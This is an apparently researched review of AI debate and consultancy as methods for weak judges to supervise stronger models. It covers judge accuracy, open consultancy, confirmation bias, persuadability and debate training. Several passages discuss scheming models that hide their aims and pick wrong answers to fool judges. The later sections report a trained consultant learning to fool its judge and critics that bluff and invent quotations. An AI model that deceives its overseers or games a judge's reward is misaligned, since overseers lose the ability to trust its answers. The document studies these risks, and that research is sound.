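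A second measurement gives some support to this explanation. The researchers showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question, without telling it which side the debater believed. For all four debaters, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and to attack the opponent more. The debaters still won more often when they argued for what they believed, as one would expect if the judge was responding partly to the position itself.

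Carro and colleagues suggest a different reason. Lying takes people more mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, which a reader may mistake for quality. They say it is unclear whether this applies to language models.

The experiments also tested speaking order. In sequential debates, where the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying, the second debater won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second debater gets one more chance to attack and has the last word. Irving and colleagues had seen a similar advantage in their pixel games.

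Kenton and colleagues, however, found that judge accuracy was about the same in sequential and simultaneous debates. The two results are compatible. If a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 65% when it speaks first, accuracy under a random order is 75%, and that average doesn't show the 20-point effect. The bias matters more in training, where it would reward a debater for its place in the order.

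### The case for letting the model choose

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argued that letting a model choose its side can be safe even if the model might be scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims from the people supervising it. Developers would have to train the model to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to argue for, the model would then have to choose them to get a high reward, whatever its aims.

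In ordinary consultancy training, the model is assigned a side at random and writes a justification for it. A non-expert then estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and the estimate becomes the model's reward. In open consultancy, the model picks the side itself, and after training, users take its pick as the final answer without asking the non-expert.

Roger writes *c*<sub>c</sub> for how convincing the model's best argument for the correct answer is, and *c*<sub>i</sub> for its best argument for the incorrect one. If the model knows both numbers, it will choose the correct answer exactly when

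*c*<sub>c</sub> > *c*<sub>i</sub>

Ordinary consultancy needs the same condition to do better than chance, and the non-expert must also be good at judging how convincing a correct argument should be. Roger therefore concludes that open consultancy is about as robust to scheming as ordinary consultancy, except when the argument for the wrong answer is at least as convincing as the argument for the right one. If the two are equally convincing, a scheming model can choose the wrong answer every time, while ordinary consultancy is right half the time by luck. Roger responds that anyone who knew a question was like this should flip a coin instead of consulting a model.

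Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate, and used a toy model to show how. In the model, the non-expert finds the correct answer more or less convincing from question to question, following a normal distribution with mean *ε* and standard deviation *σ*. The distribution for the incorrect answer has mean −*ε* and the same standard deviation. The non-expert's reactions are very noisy, meaning that *ε* is much smaller than *σ*. A debate judge compares one draw from each distribution and picks the answer with the higher draw. The judge is right with probability Φ(√2 × *ε*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If *ε* is a tenth of *σ*, the judge is right 56% of the time.

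A consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by always choosing the correct answer, because correct answers score higher on average. Under these assumptions, open consultancy is right 100% of the time. The non-expert's individual verdicts are almost useless, but over many rounds of training the consultant can still learn from them which kind of answer scores higher.

This depends heavily on the assumption that the consultant can't predict the noise, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. A consultant that knew exactly how the non-expert would react to each argument would choose the wrong answer whenever it was more convincing, and so would be right only 56% of the time, no better than the debate. In this toy model, the consultant becomes less truthful as it understands the judge better. The models that Carro and colleagues tested abandoned their own view after reading a short description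 of the judge. This is an early hint of the same effect, although the models were following a prompt and had no training in the task.

Choosing a side also lets a model reason before it commits. Suppose a model can only find out whether a mathematical statement is true by doing a long calculation. A model with an assigned side has little reason to show the calculation, because half the time the result would support the other side. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then defend the result.

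### Does convincingness depend on the format?

Akbir Khan, first author of the study that compared more and less persuasive debaters, objected to treating *c*<sub>c</sub> and *c*<sub>i</sub> as fixed properties of the arguments, because the same argument may be convincing in a consultancy and unconvincing next to a rebuttal. In Khan's example, a model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who sees only one argument might accept either, but in a debate the judge sees both and has to choose.

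Khan therefore gave the debate scores their own symbols, *d*<sub>c</sub> and *d*<sub>i</sub>, which must add up to 1. The two consultancy scores, *c*<sub>c</sub> and *c*<sub>i</sub>, could both be 0.9, and a consultant would then have no reason to prefer the truth. Khan saw no grounds for assuming that *c*<sub>c</sub> is larger than *c*<sub>i</sub>, particularly when the judge knows far less than the consultant. Where the false answer is more convincing, Khan expected ordinary consultancy to do better than consultancy in which the model chooses its side, because a scheming model with that choice would mislead the judge whenever it could.

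Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable models, largely because the exchange between the two sides often matters. Roger also conceded that the post might have overstated the advantage over ordinary consultancy. But Roger thought it was an empirical question how soon this becomes a problem and on which tasks.

Judges accepted correct answers from Michael and colleagues' human consultants more than twice as often as wrong ones, so true answers were more convincing on average even without an opponent. But GPT-4o was about equally persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories and when it debunked them. Averages aren't enough to predict which side an open consultant will argue, because it chooses again on every question. If the true answer is more convincing on 90% of questions, a fully trained consultant will still choose the false one on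 the other 10%, where the judge is easiest to fool.

A researcher who had worked on the consultancy and debate experiments raised a different objection, that Roger had compared an open format with a closed one. A model trained through debate could also choose the answer most likely to win, and would then benefit from averaging over noisy verdicts in the same way. Roger accepted this. In "distilled debate", a similar idea that Roger suggested, a model predicts which side would win a debate, and users take the prediction as the answer without holding the debate.

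### What happened when models picked their answers

Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends its preferred answer and its opponent defends the other. They used existing sessions for this comparison. They kept only the consultancies in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. In the debates, they labelled the debater whose side matched its direct answer as the protagonist.

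The first published results for open consultancy were wrong. Roger found them hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which led Kenton and colleagues to check their code. The code had selected transcripts using the weak judge's answers instead of the consultant's. They revised the results in July 2024, and the main change was that judges were more accurate with open consultancy than first reported.

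In the corrected results, judges mostly followed the consultant, so their accuracy was high when the consultant had chosen the correct answer and low when it had chosen a wrong one. The difference was smaller in open debate, where judges accepted somewhat fewer of the protagonist's correct choices but caught its wrong choices much more often.

Judges were no more accurate overall with debate than with open consultancy. On the hidden-text tasks, they were less accurate with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both formats, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. Debate has little room to help because the model chooses correctly much more often than not. If it chooses correctly 84% of the time, there are 5.25 correct choices for every wrong one. An opponent that makes the judge reject 10% of the correct choices must then also help the judge catch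 52.5% of the wrong ones, or the judge would do better to trust the model every time. When the researchers assign sides at random, catching 10% more wrong answers is enough.

The judges' trust is rather surprising, because the transcripts came from ordinary consultancies and nobody had told the judges that these consultants were usually right. The judges must have been responding to the arguments, and they would presumably have deferred even more if they had known the consultants' record.

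Judges also caught fewer errors when consultants believed the wrong answer they were defending than across all consultants defending wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. Models might also argue better for answers they believe. The existing data cannot separate the two explanations, because consultants believe wrong answers mainly on hard questions. Researchers could separate them by having two similar models defend the same wrong answer, using questions of equal difficulty where only one of them believes that answer.

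Roger was not surprised that judges missed the consultants' sincere mistakes. Roger regards open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not whether the model is mistaken. For a model that knows more than its supervisors, the important question is whether training it to be convincing would teach it to say what it believes. Kenton and colleagues did no training, so they did not test this.

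Roger proposed training a consultant to be as convincing as possible, letting it choose its side, and watching whether it starts defending answers it thinks are wrong. A harder version of the experiment would add a small reward for choosing the wrong answer. If the consultant still chose the right one, this would show that training pushed it firmly toward honesty and that the result wasn't luck.

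### Is a coin flip a fair comparison?

Roger considered open consultancy a stronger baseline for debate than a randomly assigned consultant and argued that researchers should use it instead. Open consultancy is simpler than debate, so debate ought to beat it to justify the added complexity. Roger also pointed out that open consultancy closely resembles RLHF, since the model chooses what to say in both.

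The debate researcher who replied to Roger defended the coin flip as a measurement tool, not as something to use in practice. When a model is usually right, a judge can score well just by agreeing with it, and debate and consultancy become harder to tell apart. A judge who starts at 50% confidence has one bit of information left to learn about the answer, while a judge who correctly starts at 90% has only 0.47 bits, so any difference between the two formats has to appear within that smaller amount.

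The same researcher expected supervisors to eventually focus on cases where a trusted model is likely to be wrong. In those cases, the model's chance of being right could fall back toward 50%, which would make the coin flip a more realistic test.

Both arguments seem right, but they concern different questions. Random assignment is a good way to measure whether a judge can tell true arguments from false ones. But judges in these experiments know to be suspicious, so the results can't show whether people would keep checking an adviser who is usually right.

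### Checking an adviser who is usually right

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people in this more realistic position. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about these subjects.

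For each question, participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. The researchers told them only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After revising their estimates, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had suggested as a guide for checking its answer.

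Participants without the guide were right 74% of the time and those with it 73%, a difference that was not significant. They could have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer without doing any research. The guide may have failed because much of it was unhelpful. Experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer.

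Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research was of some use. But participants often reasoned that the model was probably right if they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote that they leaned toward its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

Finding no contradiction justifies some increase in confidence. Suppose a careful search would expose 40% of the wrong answers and never cast doubt on a correct one. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer and finds nothing against it should become about 83% confident. But for the 40% of wrong answers that the search exposes, their confidence would drop to zero, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. A judge who weighs evidence correctly will not, on average, become more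 confident in wrong answers. The participants did, which suggests that they gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the model. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The study had only 12 wrong answers, so the online evidence may also have happened to be misleading for some of them.

An earlier experiment, which a longer version of the paper (2025) describes in more detail, was more like a debate. Its 192 participants each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, which had initially got three of the four right. Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers.

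| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who chatted with the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |

Reading both arguments did not significantly improve people's accuracy overall, but it did make them more accurate on questions the model got wrong. They also moved less toward the model's answer in general. This resembles open debate, where an opponent helped judges catch errors but also made them doubt some correct answers. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison on questions the model got wrong, so it needs repeating. People who read both arguments were also less well calibrated.

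Higher accuracy does not always mean that people are checking the model's answers. In 2022, Bowman and others found that people chatting with a model answered more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

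Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right. They score 82.5% without catching any errors by examining the model's arguments. If the questions are so hard that they know only 2% of the answers, they score 75.5%, almost all of it from the model. A supervision method that looks successful on moderately difficult questions may therefore stop helping on the questions where people most need it.

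The same difficulty could affect debates. The judges in the story experiments cannot tell which answer the model prefers, but a supervisor who works with a model every day will often know or be able to guess which side it would take. Recchia and colleagues therefore suggest testing supervision methods on judges who have already seen the model's own answer. They knew of no published test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

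## Which judges are misled, and when does an opponent help them?

An opponent helps a judge most when it points out something the judge didn't know and can check. People judging unfamiliar science or disputed claims about COVID-19 became more accurate after a debate, but not after a consultancy. Results with model judges were mixed. Some already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from the arguments and could be misled by them. Others repeated what the opponent said without checking it.

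### People judging science they hardly know

In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten developments in science and technology that the public knows little about, such as mirror molecules, laboratory nuclear fusion and exascale computers. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements for each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Their advantage over the judge was greater knowledge of the subject, not access to a text that the judge couldn't see.

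One pair of statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because supersonic travel wasn't viable. One debater described the Concorde's commercial flights. The other answered, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The rules required debaters to keep to one general position on each topic, so the second debater had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Judges can dismiss that claim at once if they remember the Concorde, but otherwise they have only the debaters' word for it.

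Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, saw one session, and then answered again.

| Format | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% | 58 before, 68 after |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 57 before, 73 after |

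The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Judges changed their minds more often after a consultancy than after a debate, but about as many moved away from the truth as toward it. Consultancy judges also gained more confidence than debate judges, though they became no more accurate.

The comparison between the formats is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards, 53 of 92 debate judges (57.6%) and 39 of 80 consultancy judges (48.8%) were right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The debate judges' accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing at random.

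Carro and colleagues sorted the participants by whether they held a true or a false general belief about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a false belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a true one, though neither improvement was statistically significant on its own. Even with debate, most people who started with a false belief chose the wrong statement.

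Judges' confidence was a fairly useful guide to which verdicts to trust. In a larger sample of people who had read debates, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident. Only 28% of the judgments were made with that much confidence, so a supervisor who kept only those would discard most of the judgments.

### Why people with mainstream beliefs trusted the consultant more

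Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims as true or false. General beliefs about COVID-19 don't settle claims of this kind. For example, someone who rightly thinks that masks work may still not know whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o did all the arguing. It could cite reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions.

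Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancies. The gap was much larger for judges with mainstream views than for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues reported accuracy separately for correct and wrong consultants, so readers can calculate how often each group of judges believed them.

| Judge's views on COVID-19 | Believed a correct consultant | Believed a wrong consultant | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
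|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% | 56% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% | 64% | 69% |

The two groups were about equally accurate after a debate. The main difference was that mainstream judges believed a wrong consultant far more often. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, 60% gave it up. People who accept mainstream medical advice may be more willing to accept any argument that cites scientific sources, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance, since a test of whether debate helped one group more than the other was not significant (*p* = 0.13). Debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not significant either.

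Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so after a consultancy the judges scored worse than if they had always said 50%.

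The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change, and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the COVID-19 and climate claims. That lead depends heavily on how often the consultant defends the true side. In the COVID-19 sessions, consultants did so 49% of the time, and judges ended up correct in 84% of those sessions and 37% of the rest. If judges had kept believing consultants at the same rates, consultancy would have done better than debate once consultants defended the true side more than about 70% of the time. Debate should therefore have a smaller lead, or none, in a climate experiment where consultants mostly defend the true side. Open consultancy gets the same advantage when the model usually chooses the correct side.

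### Model judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge their science debates. When not told what to believe, most of these models were right about the statements before reading the debates.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
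| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

A judge that starts at 85% accuracy can gain at most 15 points but can lose far more. A debate gives it competent arguments for the correct answer, which it usually chose already, and for a wrong answer it usually rejected. If the judge gives weight to both, its accuracy moves toward 50%. Gemma, a small open model, ended up at about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after debates, though not significantly, and fell slightly more after consultancies (84.4% to 76.6%, *p* = 0.041).

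The researchers instructed model judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic, so that some would start out wrong. With a consultant, Claude Sonnet 4 moved away from its assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one. Debate had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. In each debate, one side argued for what the judge already believed, and the judge seems to have relied on that side's arguments.

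Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and helped it whether the belief it was instructed to hold was true or false. GPT-5.2 became less accurate with a false belief, even though it was the only judge in the table that debate had significantly improved.

However, being instructed to hold a belief is different from holding it. Judges were told to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and a model could reasonably give more weight to either instruction. The results may therefore reflect how each model follows instructions as much as how it weighs evidence.

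Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judges were more accurate when given the beliefs and backgrounds of the study's human participants. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew their profiles, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile and 70.1% for the human participants. Carro and colleagues found no such advantage for judges with instructed beliefs, which were about as accurate as people. They suggest that the two sets of instructions may have differed in how far they overrode what the models knew.

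### Groups of judges

A supervisor could also ask several judges and take a majority vote. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

Much of the gain from taking a majority vote of three judges is simple arithmetic. Across the experiments that supplied the votes, 58.6% of individual judges were right after the debate. If three such judges make independent mistakes, their majority will be right 62.8% of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers observed.

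Discussion was less useful than voting. In one experiment, two to four people talked for a few minutes after reading a debate. As in consultancy, they became more confident (from 66 to 71 on average) without becoming more accurate (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after it).

Panels of language models judged debates less accurately when they had to agree. In one experiment, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were told to hold different beliefs and then read a debate. Requiring them to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels whose majority had started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When the panels did not have to agree, judges in the minority still changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority.

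In these three-judge panels, minority judges gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time, about the same gap as in the uniform seven-judge panels. If judges merely followed the majority, the two rates should be equal. The minority judges who were correct had also been more confident than those who were wrong. These results may mean that the wrong position is more persuasive among copies of the same model, but the evidence is weak. Once the researchers accounted for confidence on both sides, the difference was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.22).

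Mixing models and personas reversed the pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and personas together, so it isn't clear which change caused the reversal. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven had no reliable effect in any version.

### When the opponent knows more than the judge

Researchers can automatically check every answer to programming problems and puzzles, which makes it easier to study why some model judges benefit from an opponent and others don't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer writes a solution and a critic, played by the same model, says whether it agrees. Neither has an assigned side. A weaker judge, who can see the whole problem, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution without a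 critic.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each possible verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score combines precision *P* (how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it) with recall *R* (how many of the solutions that deserve the verdict receive it):

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. It penalizes a judge who approves everything, which accuracy may not do when most solutions are correct. In an example from Elasky and colleagues, a judge that always agreed with its consultant had an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

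| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in macro-F1 points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
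| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the last two pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain from deferring to the critic. Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the critics that didn't help, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

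The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, based on a review of judgments that turned out to be right. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did so less often once a critic was present. It tended to report the critic's disagreement without asking whether the critic was right. Since the critic had no advantage and the judge checked less in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show whether either problem alone would be enough to make debate fail. With only five pairs, the rule is still a hypothesis.

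In the three successful pairs, the judges seem to have become better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Judges who had only become stricter would have rejected more correct solutions too. A commenter had reasonably objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly, because it rewards judges who use both verdicts about equally. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge who tosses a coin scores 0.49 and one who approves everything scores 0.378, although neither can tell which solutions are correct.

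The gain in the first pair shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the exact sizes are not very reliable. Adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computation doesn't explain that result.

### When both sides are wrong

A few months earlier, in February 2026, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, had found almost the opposite. They compared debate with consultancy on programming problems and grid puzzles in 16 conditions. Debate did worse in 11, about equally well in four and better in one. Judges who saw the proposed solutions without any arguments were usually at least as accurate as judges who read a debate or consultancy.

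The worst results came from debates in which two models each proposed a solution and the judge could approve both, one or neither. When both solutions to a programming problem were wrong, a GPT-5-nano judge recognised this in 62% of consultancies but only 11% of debates. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

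In an experiment with assigned sides, that conclusion would be correct, because the researchers always include one true answer. The design therefore can't reveal this kind of mistake, and its results may overstate how well judges would do on questions that neither debater can answer.

The February results conflict with the later study less than the headline results suggest. The later study dropped the format with two proposers, and its successful pairs used more capable models. Debate did not help Qwen3-4B, one of the February judges, in the later study either. In February, debate beat consultancy in only one condition, on the puzzles with a single proposer and GPT-5-mini debaters that could pick the best of four speeches. When the debaters had that choice, judge accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1% in the debates and fell from 78.0% to 75.0% in the matching consultancies.

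### How a few fact-checks can make a judge worse

In a small experiment with Llama models, letting the judge check some of the debaters' claims made it do worse. The experimenter had a model write page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the descriptions, debated each question three times. The judge couldn't read them, but it could ask another model, the oracle, whether the text supported particular claims from the debate.

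| Judge | Wrong side won, no checks | One check | Two checks | Five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, so the harm came from checking a little.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. The smaller judge usually asked about something the wrong side had said, learned that it was true, and took this as support for that side's conclusion. For example, in a debate over whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy, the wrong side could point out that the country had lost its supply of tin. That might well be true, but it would be equally true if the country had gone on to build a stronger industry with iron. A confirmed fact supports one side only if it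 would be less likely to be true if the other side were right.

The larger judge encountered oracle errors more often. For example, it asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but nothing about a dispute, so the oracle should have replied that the text didn't address this. Instead, the oracle answered no, which made the side with the true answer look unreliable. Debaters make many statements that are substantially right but slightly inaccurate in detail, and a judge with only one or two checks may give a single failure far too much weight.

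The quote tool in the story debates partly avoids both problems, because it checks every quotation from both sides and makes few errors about wording. Still, this was one person's experiment with fairly old models. The wrong side almost never persuaded the larger judge even without the checks, so the checks could do little to help that judge.

### Models that change their minds too easily

Some judges are much easier to persuade than others, whoever is speaking to them. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with seven open models. Two models labelled the same short text, for example as sarcastic or literal. When they disagreed, one of them saw the other's label and explanation and decided again. The researchers repeated each step ten times to see how far the probability of each label had shifted. A score of 0 means no shift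 toward the other model's answer, and 1 means the largest possible shift.

Most scores were above 0.5, which is high for a single message. Models varied almost twice as much in how easily they were persuaded (a standard deviation of 0.19) as in how persuasive they were (0.10). Model size was a poor predictor of either.

A model's consistency when working alone is also a poor guide to how it will behave as a judge. On the sarcasm task, Google's Gemma 27B gave the same label all ten times for 99.95% of the texts, yet its average score as a listener was 0.89. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B often contradicted itself on the same task but scored only 0.28. Arguments sometimes backfired, making the listener surer of its original answer in about 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task.

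Laustsen and colleagues measured how much the models changed their views, but not whether the changes brought them closer to the truth. A judge that readily changes its mind could judge very well or very badly, depending on who is talking to it. Such a judge is safer in a debate than in a consultancy, because it can't agree with both sides.

Newer models also differ widely in how easily they are persuaded. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was hardly swayed by any of the five models that tried to persuade it. Gemini 3.1 had a large effect on both Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with estimates of 0.67 and 0.54. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no effect on the same two listeners, so the speaker mattered too.

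### Why debate helps some judges and not others

Access to evidence explains part of the difference. After debates, human judges were right 88% of the time in Khan and colleagues' story experiments, where they saw verified quotations. They were right 70% of the time about COVID-19, where debaters cited sources, and 58% of the time about unfamiliar science, where they had only the arguments. The tasks differ in other ways, so this ranking alone proves little, but Qwen2.5-7B was a judge in both the COVID-19 and science studies. It was 19 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy on the COVID-19 claims. On the science statements, where it had no sources, debate made it less accurate than it had been before reading any arguments.

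It also matters how far the judge is behind the debaters, both in knowledge and in the ability to follow an argument. An opponent has something useful to tell a judge who knows much less than the debaters, but a judge who is much worse at following arguments can't use it. People judging unfamiliar science lacked the facts but could see when one debater had failed to answer the other. Claude Sonnet 4 already knew most of the facts, while small models such as Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B seem to have had trouble following the arguments. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters nor too far behind them, though they didn't vary the gap directly. The results of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggest that, for the weakest judges, it may be better to have the two models work through their disagreement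 together.

The task also matters. A counterexample can settle a dispute about a program, but only if the judge works through it instead of trusting the critic. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs often didn't work through the counterexamples.

The models in all these experiments are a generation or more behind the strongest ones of December 2026, so the scores of particular judges will soon be out of date. Newer judges will know more and check more, but newer debaters will also make better cases for wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends measuring whether the critic spots errors better than the judge, and whether the judge checks what the critic says, before relying on debate with any new pair of critic and judge. Measuring the critic's advantage requires questions with known answers, so on problems that nobody can yet solve, a supervisor would have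 to assume that the advantage carries over from easier ones.

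## What happens when models are trained to win these arguments?

Training models to win debates about stories hidden from the judges made the judges slightly more accurate, but training consultants on the same stories did not. On mathematics problems, a model trained against a judge without an opponent soon learned to fool the judge. Training critics alongside the model largely prevented this, although the critics learned to bluff, nitpick and sometimes invent quotations.

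### Turning a verdict into a reward

Best-of-*N* sampling picks from arguments that a model already writes. Training changes the model itself, so over many rounds it can come to write arguments it would almost never have produced at first.

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described an early version of the training loop. Each round starts with a question about a story that the judge cannot see. One model, built from Anthropic's Claude 2, writes an argument for each of the two answers. The judge, also a model, reads both arguments and gives each answer a probability. If *p* is the probability for the answer that an argument defends, the reward for that argument is in effect

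ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If the judge gives answer A an 80% probability, the argument for A earns 1.39 and the argument for B earns −1.39. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the debater more likely to produce arguments like the winning one and less likely to produce arguments like the losing one. These rewards don't depend on the answer key, so the truth affects the debater's training only if it sways the judge.

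Earlier debaters at Anthropic had often failed to engage with their opponents, so Radhakrishnan had each side write a single argument without seeing the other's. The debaters won more often as training went on, and best-of-*N* sampling improved them further, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when Radhakrishnan also trained it on the correct answers. A second judge, trained the same way but shown only the questions and answers, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge seems to have become better at reading arguments. Radhakrishnan suspected that models of that generation were too weak to show a benefit from better debaters.

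### What an opponent adds during training

The following year, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael did find such a benefit in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate the QuALITY stories over two turns. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was more capable but couldn't read the story. It initially agreed 72% of the time with consultants that hadn't yet been trained in consultancy, so the researchers fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts from earlier experiments. This made its stated confidence much more realistic.

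To produce training data, one debater wrote two versions of its speech at each turn, and the debate continued from both. Each debate therefore had four possible endings. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer across the endings that followed from it. Training then shifted the model toward the better speech in each pair. For speeches with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the target preference for the first was

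*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)</sup>)

If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is 80%. A pair with nearly equal scores has a target close to 50%, so it changes the model very little.

The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points (*p* < 10<sup>−6</sup>). Judges also became more accurate on the harder third of the questions, where the starting model chose the wrong answer when it could pick its own side.

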